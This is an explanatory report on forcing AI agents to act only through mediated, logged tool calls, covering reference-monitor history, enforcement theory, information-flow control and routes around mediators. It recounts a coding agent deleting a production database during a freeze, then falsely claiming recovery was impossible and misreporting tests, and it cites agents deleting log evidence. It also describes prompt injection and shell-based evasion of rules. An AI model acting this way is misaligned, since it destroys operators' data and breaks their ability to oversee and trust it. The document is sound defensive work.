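# Requiring AI agents to act only through logged, inspectable tool calls

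## What mediated tool calls are and why they are required

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out actions such as deleting a file, paying a bill or sending a message. In most current systems, the model requests these actions through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary code then executes the request. An agent is a language model that makes tool calls in a loop and receives the result of each one before making the next.

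One proposal for controlling AI agents is to make tool calls their only means of acting and to send every call through a component they cannot alter. This component, the mediator, can allow a call, refuse it or hold it until a person decides, and it records what happened. Engineers also call it a gateway, a firewall or a reference monitor. Security engineers developed the underlying idea for shared military computers in the early 1970s, and much, but not all, of their reasoning applies to agents.

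### The agent loop and the place of the mediator

The harness is the ordinary program around the model that assembles its input, carries out its requests and manages its memory. The two work in a loop. On each turn, the harness sends the model text containing the task, descriptions of the available tools and a history of the run so far, and the model responds with more text. If part of that text has the agreed form of a tool call, the harness parses it and passes it to the tool's software, which runs and returns a result. The harness adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer with no tool call, when a budget runs out, or when somebody intervenes. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, stress that nobody knows beforehand how long the loop will run, what it will cost or which path it will take,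 because the model decides each step only when it reaches it.

Suppose that Ana asks an agent to pay invoice 4821, for 1,840 euros, to Norte Supplies. A normal run might contain six calls.

| Call | What the agent requests | Effect outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| search_mail | Messages that mention invoice 4821 | None; it reads Ana's mailbox |
| read_mail | The full text of the supplier's message | None |
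| lookup_payee | The bank account on file for Norte Supplies | None |
| request_approval | Ana's consent to pay 1,840 euros to that account | Ana receives a question |
| send_payment | A transfer of 1,840 euros | Money leaves the company |
| send_mail | A confirmation to Norte Supplies | Text leaves the company |

The words "send_payment, 1,840 euros" move no money until a program with access to the bank acts on them. The mediator checks the call before that happens, after the harness has parsed it and before the tool runs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working mediator called Aegis. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, however deeply nested, scans the text for signs of risk, and compares the call with the operator's policies, which are machine-checkable rules about what may go ahead. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it, or marks it as pending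 until a human reviews it. For Ana's company, a sensible policy would allow the three lookups, hold any payment that lacks a matching approval from Ana, and block any payment to an account missing from the payee register.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes a system that treats the model's outputs as proposals rather than commands. In this architecture, the model's reasoning can vary from run to run, and it can be wrong or influenced by an attacker. But the code that authorises and executes a call must always give the same answer for the same inputs, and must refuse when the rules are unclear.

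### Where the idea comes from

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence at the time was to put a barrier around the machine and clear everyone inside it to the same level, which didn't protect against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run his own programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what that user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and permissions in the cells. The row for Ana's payment agent would have "read" under her mailbox and the payee register, and "pay, with approval" under the company's bank account.

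Anderson attached three conditions, and each came with a reason:

- **Tamper-proof.** If a user can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
- **Always invoked.** If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus themselves, and have to meet the other two conditions.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test the whole mechanism. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

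The report's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so access was not always checked. The operating system was also inadequate as the checking mechanism itself. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

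A large language model fails the size condition because nobody can analyse and test it completely, so it cannot be its own mediator, however well its developers have trained it. Sharma and Shah likewise treat the policy engine, the code that validates permissions, the sandbox and the audit subsystem as trusted, but not language models, summarisers or heuristic classifiers. A classifier may still provide input, for instance by flagging an attachment that looks like personal data, but fixed code has to use that input to allow or refuse the call.

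In the same report, Anderson thought that even the insecure machines of 1972 could support a secure query system, where users could only look things up in a database, on two main conditions. The system had to check every reference to the data, and users had to have no way to use it for general programming. He added that someone could still have planted a hidden entrance in the underlying software. An agent with Ana's six tools is like those query users, while an agent that can write and run arbitrary programs is like the general programmers, for whom Anderson judged that no commercially available system was safe.

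In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the always-invoked condition among their design principles for protecting information and called it complete mediation, the name it still has. It requires a check for authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and it depends on a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If the mediator cleared Norte Supplies in March and somebody changed the account number in April, reusing the March result would send the money to the wrong place.

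Mediation can be complete only with respect to a stated class of actions. An engineer can investigate whether every payment from the company's account goes through the mediator, but the claim that "the agent can do nothing unsupervised" is too vague to test.

### How far a tool call resembles a system call

Ordinary programs already work in a similar way. A word processor cannot write to the disk directly. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system, and the kernel checks permissions and does the writing. Sharma and Shah present tools as the agent's counterpart to system calls, and the parallel holds up to a point. In both cases, the code making the request cannot access the resource directly and must go through other code that can refuse.

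Tool calls differ from system calls in how their meaning is defined. As Steinder and Franke explain, the system call that opens a file takes a path, some flags and a mode, and a published standard fixes what it does. An analyst can therefore examine a program, work out which system calls it needs, and forbid the rest. A tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model interprets afresh each time, and which tools the model will call depends on that interpretation. Steinder and Franke imagine an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls a tool named delete_records with a wildcard, a symbol that matches everything. The call deletes the records even though it is well formed and the agent may have every right to use the tool.

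Side effects are also a problem because tools often don't declare them. Steinder and Franke want platforms to classify each call as reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for it, as a refund does) or irreversible, and to require higher authorisation for irreversible calls. The right class depends on the call's arguments as well as the tool. Ana's send_payment call, for example, is compensable if Norte Supplies is honest but probably irreversible if the account belongs to a thief.

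A kernel's system calls stay fixed while a program runs, but an agent may discover new tools halfway through a task or find that someone has updated an old one. Sharma and Shah propose that a privileged component admit each new tool, and attach permissions and logging rules to it, before the agent can use it. Permission also depends on more than it does in a kernel. A kernel can usually decide whether a program may write to a file by checking the user and the file. Whether the agent should be allowed to call send_payment depends on what Ana approved one call earlier and on whether the email that started the task was genuine.

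A mediator can therefore check a call's form and any fact it can look up, but it has no general way to check whether the call is what Ana meant.

### The reasons for the requirement

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze that should have prevented any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). According to a post by Lemkin quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and "that it had destroyed all database versions", but the rollback worked.

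Most of the detail here comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. It is less clear why the agent gave a false answer. Lemkin thought it might have fabricated the answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

One reason to require mediated tool calls is prevention. The agent was able to ignore the freeze. Lemkin complained that apps like Replit gave him no way to enforce one, and he reported that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after he posted that complaint. By his account, he had also told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do something it went on to do. Steinder and Franke describe what was missing: "The platform must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request." Masad's remedies were mostly of this kind. Replit began to separate development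 databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat without touching the code. A mediator enforces limits on each tool call. If it had a rule against deletions in production during a freeze, it would have refused the delete command, however the model interpreted its instructions.

The false answer about the rollback shows why an agent's own account is not enough as evidence. The agent truthfully confessed that it had run commands without authorisation and falsely stated that the data could not be recovered, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the two. It also said it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and no reader of the conversation can tell whether that describes anything real. Lemkin wrote that in the days before, the agent had produced fake data and fake reports and had misreported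 a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of code. He told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it. He would have needed evidence to do so, and a log written by the mediator would have shown which deletion commands ran, what the database returned, and whether the agent had tried a rollback before saying it was impossible.

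A single incident doesn't show how often this happens. Steinder and Franke cite research in which agents under pressure fabricated reports of success, deleted log evidence or took covert actions to avoid abandoning a task. They conclude that a platform cannot trust an agent's report of its own status, although operating systems have long trusted such reports from ordinary programs. Whether a false report is strategic or a plain error hardly affects the case for logging, since it misinforms the person relying on it either way. If agents sometimes delete evidence, the log has to be stored somewhere they cannot write to.

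The remaining reason is that typed calls make systems easier to get right, which would matter even if no agent ever misbehaved. Sharma and Shah want each tool's definition to include its version, a schema for its inputs, the checks to run beforehand and the expected outputs. If the supplier's email gives the amount as "1.840", using the full stop to mark thousands as much of Europe does, a bank that receives the amount as free text might read it as €1.84. If send_payment accepts only a whole number of cents, the model must choose 184000 or 184, and the mediator can compare that number with the one Ana approved.

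Typed calls also help people find where a failure began, which in a long run can be many steps before the symptom appears. Steinder and Franke give the example of an out-of-date memory entry at step 3 that causes a visible failure at step 18. A success code from a tool doesn't show that the step was correct, because a tool can run without error on the wrong input. If Norte Supplies writes a month later to ask where its money is, and the log holds the arguments and result of every call, somebody can see within minutes which step went wrong. Either lookup_payee returned the wrong account and the payee register needs fixing, or the model garbled the correct account when it called send_payment and the agent needs fixing.

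### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that somebody can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. If a company builds an agent that leaves no evidence, even excellent auditors can't find out what it did. This supports the paper's main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

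People also confuse logging, monitoring and mediation. The differences are easiest to see when something goes wrong. Suppose Ana's agent requests a payment of 18,400 euros instead of 1,840.

- **Logging** means recording. The company ends up with an accurate entry for a payment ten times too large.
- **Monitoring** means watching. A person or a program following the run may notice the figure and raise an alarm, perhaps in time and perhaps an hour after the transfer.
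- **Mediation** means being able to refuse. The call cannot go ahead until the mediator has compared 18,400 with the approved 1,840, and the mediator blocks it.

A system can have one of these without the others. The observability tools that developers use for debugging record an agent's steps but cannot stop them. Two research systems, AgentSpec and AGrail, block agent actions at run time, but according to Nian and colleagues, both keep a history in working memory while the agent runs and neither saves a durable audit record. An operator of such a system could stop the bad payment but be unable to prove a year later that it had been stopped.

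Mediation and logging belong together because the mediator already has every call in full, the rule it applied and the decision it reached, so recording them takes little extra work. Nian and colleagues accordingly treat run-time enforcement as one of the main ways to make a system auditable. The mediator's log also contains information that no other record has. For example, a bank statement lists only the payments that went through, while the log also shows that the agent requested 18,400 euros on Tuesday, was refused, and then requested 1,840.

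### The objection from flexibility and speed

The main complaint about mediated tool calls is that they make agents slower and less useful. Nian and colleagues describe the concern as "too expensive, too invasive, or too awkward to implement at runtime", and they have a good answer on speed. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, while the model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Waiting for human approval causes most of the delay. If Ana, the approver, is at lunch, request_approval takes an hour, and better engineering can't shorten that. The operator can only limit these delays by choosing carefully which calls need a human decision.

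The harder problem is the loss of flexibility, because agents are appealing largely for their ability to handle situations nobody planned for. If Norte Supplies sends its invoice in an unusual compressed format, an agent with a command line can write a short script to open it, but Ana's agent, which has only six tools, is stuck until a developer builds a seventh. Companies have many odd files and half-documented systems, and if these keep requiring new tools, people may end up doing by hand the work the agent was supposed to automate.

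Some proponents, such as Sharma and Shah, answer that the restriction applies only to an agent's effects, so the agent can plan however it likes and operators can add tools as needed. Others, such as Steinder and Franke, cite POSIX, the standard behind the system calls of Unix-like machines, and the later Kubernetes, which manages software across clusters of machines. They say each fixed a small set of well-defined operations, which let developers write programs that ran anywhere. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because those standards succeeded by defining exactly what each operation means, and that problem is still unsolved for agents' tools.

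Anderson's report suggests a better reply, that weak controls are expensive too. Because the Air Force could not trust its shared computers, it paid for separate machines for separate jobs and for clearing every user of a system for the most secret file on it. The report estimated that secure sharing might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent. A company unsure about its agent faces similar costs. It can keep the agent away from the bank account and have Ana pay the invoices herself, or it can have someone watch every step, which saves little. With a mediator that enforces a payment limit and an approval rule, the company can give the agent the job.

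How convincing this is depends on the job. Paying invoices takes a handful of operations that anyone in the accounts department could list, so an agent limited to a fixed set of tools loses little. An agent that explores an unfamiliar codebase, like Anderson's general programmers, needs to run programs that nobody has written yet. The requirement limits such agents the most and is hardest for them to meet.

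## What a mediator can and cannot guarantee

### The guarantee and its premises

A mediator offers a conditional guarantee about a stated class of effects, such as payments from the company's bank account. If every route to a payment passes through the mediator, and the mediator writes a record before it releases the call, then every payment has a record. So if the mediator never recorded a payment, the payment did not happen. Someone who reads the log later can draw the same conclusion only if no records have gone missing.

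A mediator cannot guarantee that every logged call took effect. A record of a payment call does not prove that money moved, because the mediator may have refused the call or the bank's server may have been down. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, therefore separates attempts from effects. A refused request belongs in the audit history but not in the sequence of completed effects.

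Companies usually want a guarantee against forbidden payments as well as unrecorded ones. Ferrando uses induction to prove, under certain conditions, that no forbidden payment happens. At the start, none has happened. A refused call changes nothing, and a released call has passed a check against everything that happened before it, so the history still contains no forbidden payment afterwards. The two guarantees together depend on six premises, and engineers have to secure each of them.

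| Premise | What secures it | How it could fail for Ana's company |
|---|---|---|
| Every route to a payment passes the mediator | Only the mediator holds the bank credentials, and the agent cannot reach the bank any other way | A developer gives the agent a web browser, and Ana's mailbox contains a bank password |
| The record comes before the release | The mediator saves the record to durable storage and refuses the call if saving fails | The mediator crashes after sending the transfer but before writing the record |
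| The record survives | The log sits where the agent cannot write | Somebody deletes the entry |
| The mediator checks each call against the true history | It handles payment calls one at a time | Two identical calls arrive together, and both pass on one approval |
| The rule rejects every forbidden call | People test the rule and the facts it relies on | The rule asks whether Ana approved a payment but not which one |
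| A refusal or a failure stops the call | The mediator refuses by default when a check crashes or times out | The approval service is down, and the mediator lets the call through |

The premise that a mediator covers every route to an action is harder to satisfy than it may seem. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

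### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Even if all these premises hold, there are policies that no mediator can enforce. A run is a sequence of events, such as calls, results and approvals, and a policy is a test of which runs are acceptable. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the current run so far, not on what will happen next or what would have happened in other runs. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some definite bad thing never happens.

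More exactly, a policy P is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a point of no return. Write σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i events. Then:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i] followed by τ ∉ P

The proof relies on the monitor's inability to predict later events. Suppose the history so far is unacceptable, but a later event could repair it. If the monitor waits for that event, the run may end first, violating the policy. The monitor therefore has to halt the run immediately, which is correct only if no later event could have repaired the history. It must also reject any bad run after a finite number of steps, because otherwise it would never stop that run.

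"Safety" is a technical term here, and a policy can be a safety property without being important. A ban on the word "cheers" in emails to suppliers is a safety property. So is ordinary access control, where the bad thing is an unauthorized operation.

When several monitors enforce safety properties side by side, together they enforce all of them, so a company can write many small rules instead of one large one. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original. A mediator that refuses every payment therefore perfectly enforces the rule against unapproved payments. To exclude such solutions, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), also require a monitor to be transparent, meaning it must preserve runs that already obey the policy.

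### The invoice rule as a state machine

Suppose Ana's company wants to block any payment without an earlier approval of the same payee and amount. To enforce this rule, the mediator has to keep track of earlier calls, while it could enforce a cap of 5,000 euros per payment by checking only the current call. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and checking agents' actions, likewise separates contracts on single calls from specifications over sequences of calls.

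A small state machine can provide the memory. Its state is the set of approvals that the agent has not yet used, which is empty at the start. It has four transitions:

- When Ana approves amount a for payee p, add the pair (p, a) to the set.
- When the agent asks to pay a to p and the pair is in the set, remove the pair and release the call.
- When the agent asks to pay a to p and the pair is not in the set, refuse the call and leave the set alone.
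- On any other event, leave the set alone.

Here is a run in which the agent makes two mistakes.

| Event | Mediator's response | Unused approvals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Releases the call | None |
| request_approval (Norte, 1,840) | Releases the call, and Ana receives the question | None |
| Ana approves (Norte, 1,840) | Adds the approval | (Norte, 1,840) |
| send_payment (Norte, 18,400) | Refuses | (Norte, 1,840) |
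| send_payment (Norte, 1,840) | Releases the call | None |
| send_payment (Norte, 1,840) | Refuses | None |

The rule is a safety property because a payment made on Tuesday without Ana's approval still breaks the rule if she approves it on Wednesday. The machine is slightly stricter than the rule. The rule as worded would allow the last payment in the table, since an earlier approval has the same payee and amount. The machine blocks that payment because it removes each approval after use, which prevents double payment. If Norte Supplies might send two genuine invoices for 1,840 euros, the machine should also store invoice numbers.

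The correct payment goes through after the refusal only because a refused call leaves the state unchanged. Schneider's monitors end the run at the first attempted violation, but he notes that also letting them notify the program so it can try something else would not change which policies they can enforce. Ferrando warns against a monitor that evaluates attempts instead of effects. Once the agent had asked for 18,400 euros, that monitor would stay in a state of violation and refuse every later call, including the payment Ana wants.

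The approval event has to come from Ana's answer, since an agent's statement that she approved is only text from the model. The event also has to include enough detail to identify what she approved. Ferrando tested this with an agent workflow that needed approval to send reports about computer incidents, using eight constructed requests, six of them unsafe. With full information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and released the other two. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the data available to the approval monitor, it accepted an approval for one incident as approval for another, and an unsafe report was sent. When that monitor had no access to approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. The requests were scripted, so the test shows how the mechanism can fail but not how often real agents would trigger the failure.

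Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's result to gates in front of irreversible tool calls. Excluding the policy that no run satisfies, such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise, given its memory and the facts available to it. Examples include a daily spending cap for each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

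A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients also has the right form, but a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal data. Ray measured the effects of using a fallible judge by having a small language model screen another agent's calls for attacks. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the model blocked 78 percent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. The invoice rule avoids this problem because it only compares names and numbers.

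### Promises about the future

Suppose the agent also handles customer returns, and the company wants a rule that every return the agent accepts is eventually refunded. This rule is a liveness property, a policy that something good does happen. Schneider's equivalent example is a guarantee that customers receive the service they paid for.

A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce the rule that the agent must eventually pay the refund. However long the customer has waited, the agent could still pay on its next call, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the agent would also ensure that it never pays.

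Adding a deadline does not let a monitor guarantee a refund. "Within ten days" is a safety property, because the rule is definitely broken once ten days pass without a refund. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because it cannot keep time from passing. A monitor can enforce "within ten more calls" by halting the agent before it uses all ten, but the customer then gets no refund. Schneider draws the same distinction between seconds and execution steps for a rule limiting how long a user may wait for a resource.

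Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can do more if it can also suppress or insert events. Such a monitor, which they call an edit automaton, can hold back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they have happened, then release them together once the series is complete. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. For returns, the mediator could hold the message that accepts the return until the agent also requests the refund, then release both, so the customer receives no promise if the agent never requests the refund.

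This technique covers the policies called renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes (the run from its start up to some point) are acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as a rule that an agent must eventually perform an audit if it does anything.

A monitor cannot enforce the general rule that every return is eventually refunded by holding back the agent's actions until it owes no refunds. If the agent always accepts a new return before it pays the previous refund, it may eventually pay every customer while always owing someone. The monitor would then hold everything back forever.

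Pretending that an action has happened also has practical limits. If the agent emails Norte Supplies and needs the reply, the email has to go out. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example of an action that a monitor cannot fake and later undo, and note that some actions depend on when they happen. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Ray's gates cannot use the technique at all, because they must decide on each irreversible call before it happens. Under a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, releasing the payment risks a confirmation that never comes, while refusing it blocks a run that might have followed the rule.

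Checking the agent's plan before it starts can get around some of these limits, because the plan shows what the agent may do later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write their whole plan as a short program before calling any tool. The program is translated into a state machine, and a model checker examines every path through it. The checker can establish, for example, that a plan never finishes with an incident ticket still open. If a path fails the check, the agent's model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

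Checking a plan before it runs suits routine work better than exploration, since the agent must commit to the plan before seeing the data. The check also covers only which calls the plan makes, not whether they succeed. Even if every path through a plan provably includes a refund call, the bank can still reject the transfer.

### Secrecy and data labels

A rule such as "The agent must not reveal our bank balance to Norte Supplies" cannot be checked by inspecting the messages from a single run. Whether a message reveals the balance depends on what the agent would have written if the balance had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

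*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) illustrates the problem with a system that holds one secret bit and can output 0, 1 or the secret. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that outputs must not depend on secrets. A restricted version that always outputs the secret leaks it, even though every run of that version was already possible in the original system. Policies like this one apply to sets of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider call them hyperproperties.

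A mediator never breaks a safety property by forbidding more runs, but it can break secrecy, because the pattern of the remaining runs may depend on the secret. Checking secrecy also requires comparing runs, so an auditor can't do it with a perfect log of just one run.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that prevents the leak but also blocks much else. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading any file. A similar ban would stop Ana's agent from confirming the payment, since it has already read her mailbox. Data labels are a finer-grained version of the same approach.

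*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other shows whether it comes from a trusted source. Data combined from several sources keeps the restrictions of each. For example, if Ana, Luis and Marta may read one document, and Luis, Marta and Norte Supplies may read another, only Luis and Marta may read a summary of both. The summary counts as trusted only if both documents do. Because the system cannot trace precisely which parts of a model's input influenced its output, the output inherits the combined labels of the whole input.

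Before each call, fixed code checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may allow an action with serious consequences only if the request comes from trusted data, and allow data to be sent only to people permitted to read it.

Used alone, these rules would severely limit the agent as soon as it read an outside email, because everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the planning model, which receives only the name of a variable holding the supplier's email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and puts the amount into another variable.

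CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, works in a similar way. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that its planning model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from and who may read it. Instructions hidden in the supplier's email can corrupt the amount, but they cannot add a new call to the program. They can still influence which planned calls run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that untrusted data may steer the program into one branch or another.

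Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. They counted 152 successful attacks against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES when neither had policy checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either.

The agents differed in how much work they could still do. On banking tasks without attacks, the checks cut the plain agent's completion rate from 98.8 to 37.5 percent, while FIDES completed 52.5 percent with the same checks. These figures are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. FIDES's average lead over the plain agent was 8 percent with GPT-4o and 16 percent with the stronger o1.

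FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data cannot flow directly into a call that the wrong people can see. This is weaker than full secrecy because an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any outwardly visible call after the agent had read something confidential.

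*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's tracking can miss information carried by a step the program did not take, since there is no event to label. It proposes a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that secret data cannot affect what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The test is narrow, but it suggests that a stronger guarantee need not make an agent less useful.

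### Information inside permitted calls

An agent can also leak information through calls it is allowed to make. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that nothing reaches the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to shared files and messages isn't enough, because the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode information in it. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take far more drastic measures.

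For Ana's agent, the equivalents of the bill include the reference on a bank transfer and the wording of the confirmation email. The mediator can inspect both in full and still have no reason to block them, because the payee, amount and recipient are all correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, an injected instruction can put sensitive data into a plausible message. Labels catch the data if it flows openly into the text, but they help less when the information is conveyed by the choice between two harmless phrases.

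Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into such a channel. In Ana's case, the mediator could write the confirmation from a template, filling in the invoice number and the approved amount, so the agent would decide only whether to send it. That would work well for routine confirmations but badly for an agent that negotiates prices. Lampson also described covert channels, which nobody designed for communication, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. He thought closing them was possible but might take substantial resources, and that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might instead limit how much information these channels could carry.

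He also observed that when a program does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. A mediator's log can preserve the exact text that left the company, which gives investigators something to examine if they later suspect a leak. They may still be unable to tell whether the text had a second meaning.

### What a complete log leaves open

Even if every premise holds and the log contains every call Ana's agent made, a record of send_payment shows only that the mediator released a request with that name and the recorded arguments. A faulty or malicious tool can do something different inside the call. The bank's statement is better evidence that the money reached Norte Supplies.

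A series of permitted calls can also do harm that no single call does. If the company waives approval for payments under 2,000 euros, the agent can send 1,840 euros to the same account ten times without approval. A daily cap per payee would stop this, but only if someone anticipated the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce agents' behaviour, rates run-time monitors as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but finds that their guarantees cover only one step or a short stretch of a run.

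The log doesn't prove why the agent acted. If the agent paid a thief, the payment record would look the same whether the model garbled an account number, obeyed an instruction planted in an email or pursued an aim of its own. Other records can make one explanation much more likely, for instance if they show that the agent had just opened an email containing the thief's account number. Asking the agent is less reliable, since it may give a false answer, as Replit's agent did when it wrongly told Lemkin that his database couldn't be recovered.

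Finally, somebody has to read the log. If nobody is assigned to check it, the mediator can correctly record every fraudulent payment for months without anyone at the company knowing.

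## Closing the routes around the tool interface

A company that wants every payment to pass through its mediator has to find every way the agent could make one, and the agent's tool list won't show them all. Suppose Ana's developer wants the payment agent to open oddly compressed invoices and gives it a shell, a tool that runs any command typed into it. The agent now has seven tools, and only send_payment is labeled as a way to move money. But a shell command can also contact the bank, read a saved password, or leave a script that does either one later.

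### An inventory of effects

Engineers can find such routes by listing the effects they care about and asking what could produce each one. *Metis* (2026), which describes a mediating layer for software agents, supports this approach with a study of the permission checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code could produce equivalent effects through tools with different checks, so a gate has to report which paths to an effect it covers. The inventory for Ana's agent might look like this.

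| Effect | Routes that are easy to miss | Where a mediator can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or reading files | Scripts, test runs, the private code of another tool | In the operating system |
| Starting processes | Installers, project settings that run commands at start-up | In the operating system |
| Sending data over the network | Package downloads, any program with its own web client | At a proxy that is the only way out |
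| Using credentials | Configuration files, a password in Ana's mailbox, a key supplied by an attacker | At the mediator, if it alone holds the keys |
| Acting through other agents | Messages, shared files, chat channels that other agents read | At the message, and again at the other agent's tools |
| Scheduling later jobs | The system scheduler, start-up files, code that a build server runs overnight | When the agent creates the job, and again when the job runs |
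| Using tools on other companies' servers | Web search or code execution at the model provider, remote connectors | Only at the outgoing request |

The table includes start-up because developers still overlook it, although Saltzer and Schroeder included it in complete mediation in 1975. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest one, a developer opened a downloaded project whose settings file contained a command, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has answered.

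Other agents are a route around the tool interface because an agent with few tools can ask one with many for help. Nobody has to design a channel between them. After a security exercise, Anthropic's staff shared a working malicious prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack.

The last row is the hardest to deal with. Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers while producing the model's reply, so the customer's harness never dispatches the call and the customer's mediator cannot refuse it. The customer can leave the tool switched off or accept that its effects fall outside the guarantee. A local mediator can at least check requests to remote connectors, but as Anthropic notes, the operators of those connectors can change what they do at any time after the customer approves them. A locally installed tool stays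 the same until somebody updates it.

An operator will sometimes find a tool whose effects nobody can describe. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's calls into transactions, either rejects calls whose resources or effects cannot be described or records them as boundary violations. Rejecting such calls preserves the guarantee that the agent acts only through inspectable calls, while recording them only alerts whoever reads the log to an exception.

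### Why a shell defeats a list of permitted tools

A list of permitted tools limits an agent only if each tool has limited powers. The shell takes a line of text that can start any program on the machine, so an agent permitted to use the shell can do whatever those programs can do. Operators usually respond by writing rules about what the text may contain. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found most of them incomplete, because a rule matches the text of a command, and many commands with different text have the same effect. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that all eight production coding agents in the study approved some commands whose effects broke the policy.

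Better rules would not solve the underlying problem because, in the words of a UT Austin lecture, "Tool-layer rules govern tool calls, not the processes they start." Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a rule on shell commands is not a security boundary around a program. It also explains that a rule against reading a file blocks the agent's own file tools and some recognised shell commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

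A shell also makes the log less complete. According to a shell tool's description for the model in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness doesn't track which files a command touched. The description suggests running a version-control command afterwards to find out. If Ana's agent runs a script called unpack_invoice, the mediator's record will contain the script's name and printed output, but perhaps nothing about the forty files it wrote.

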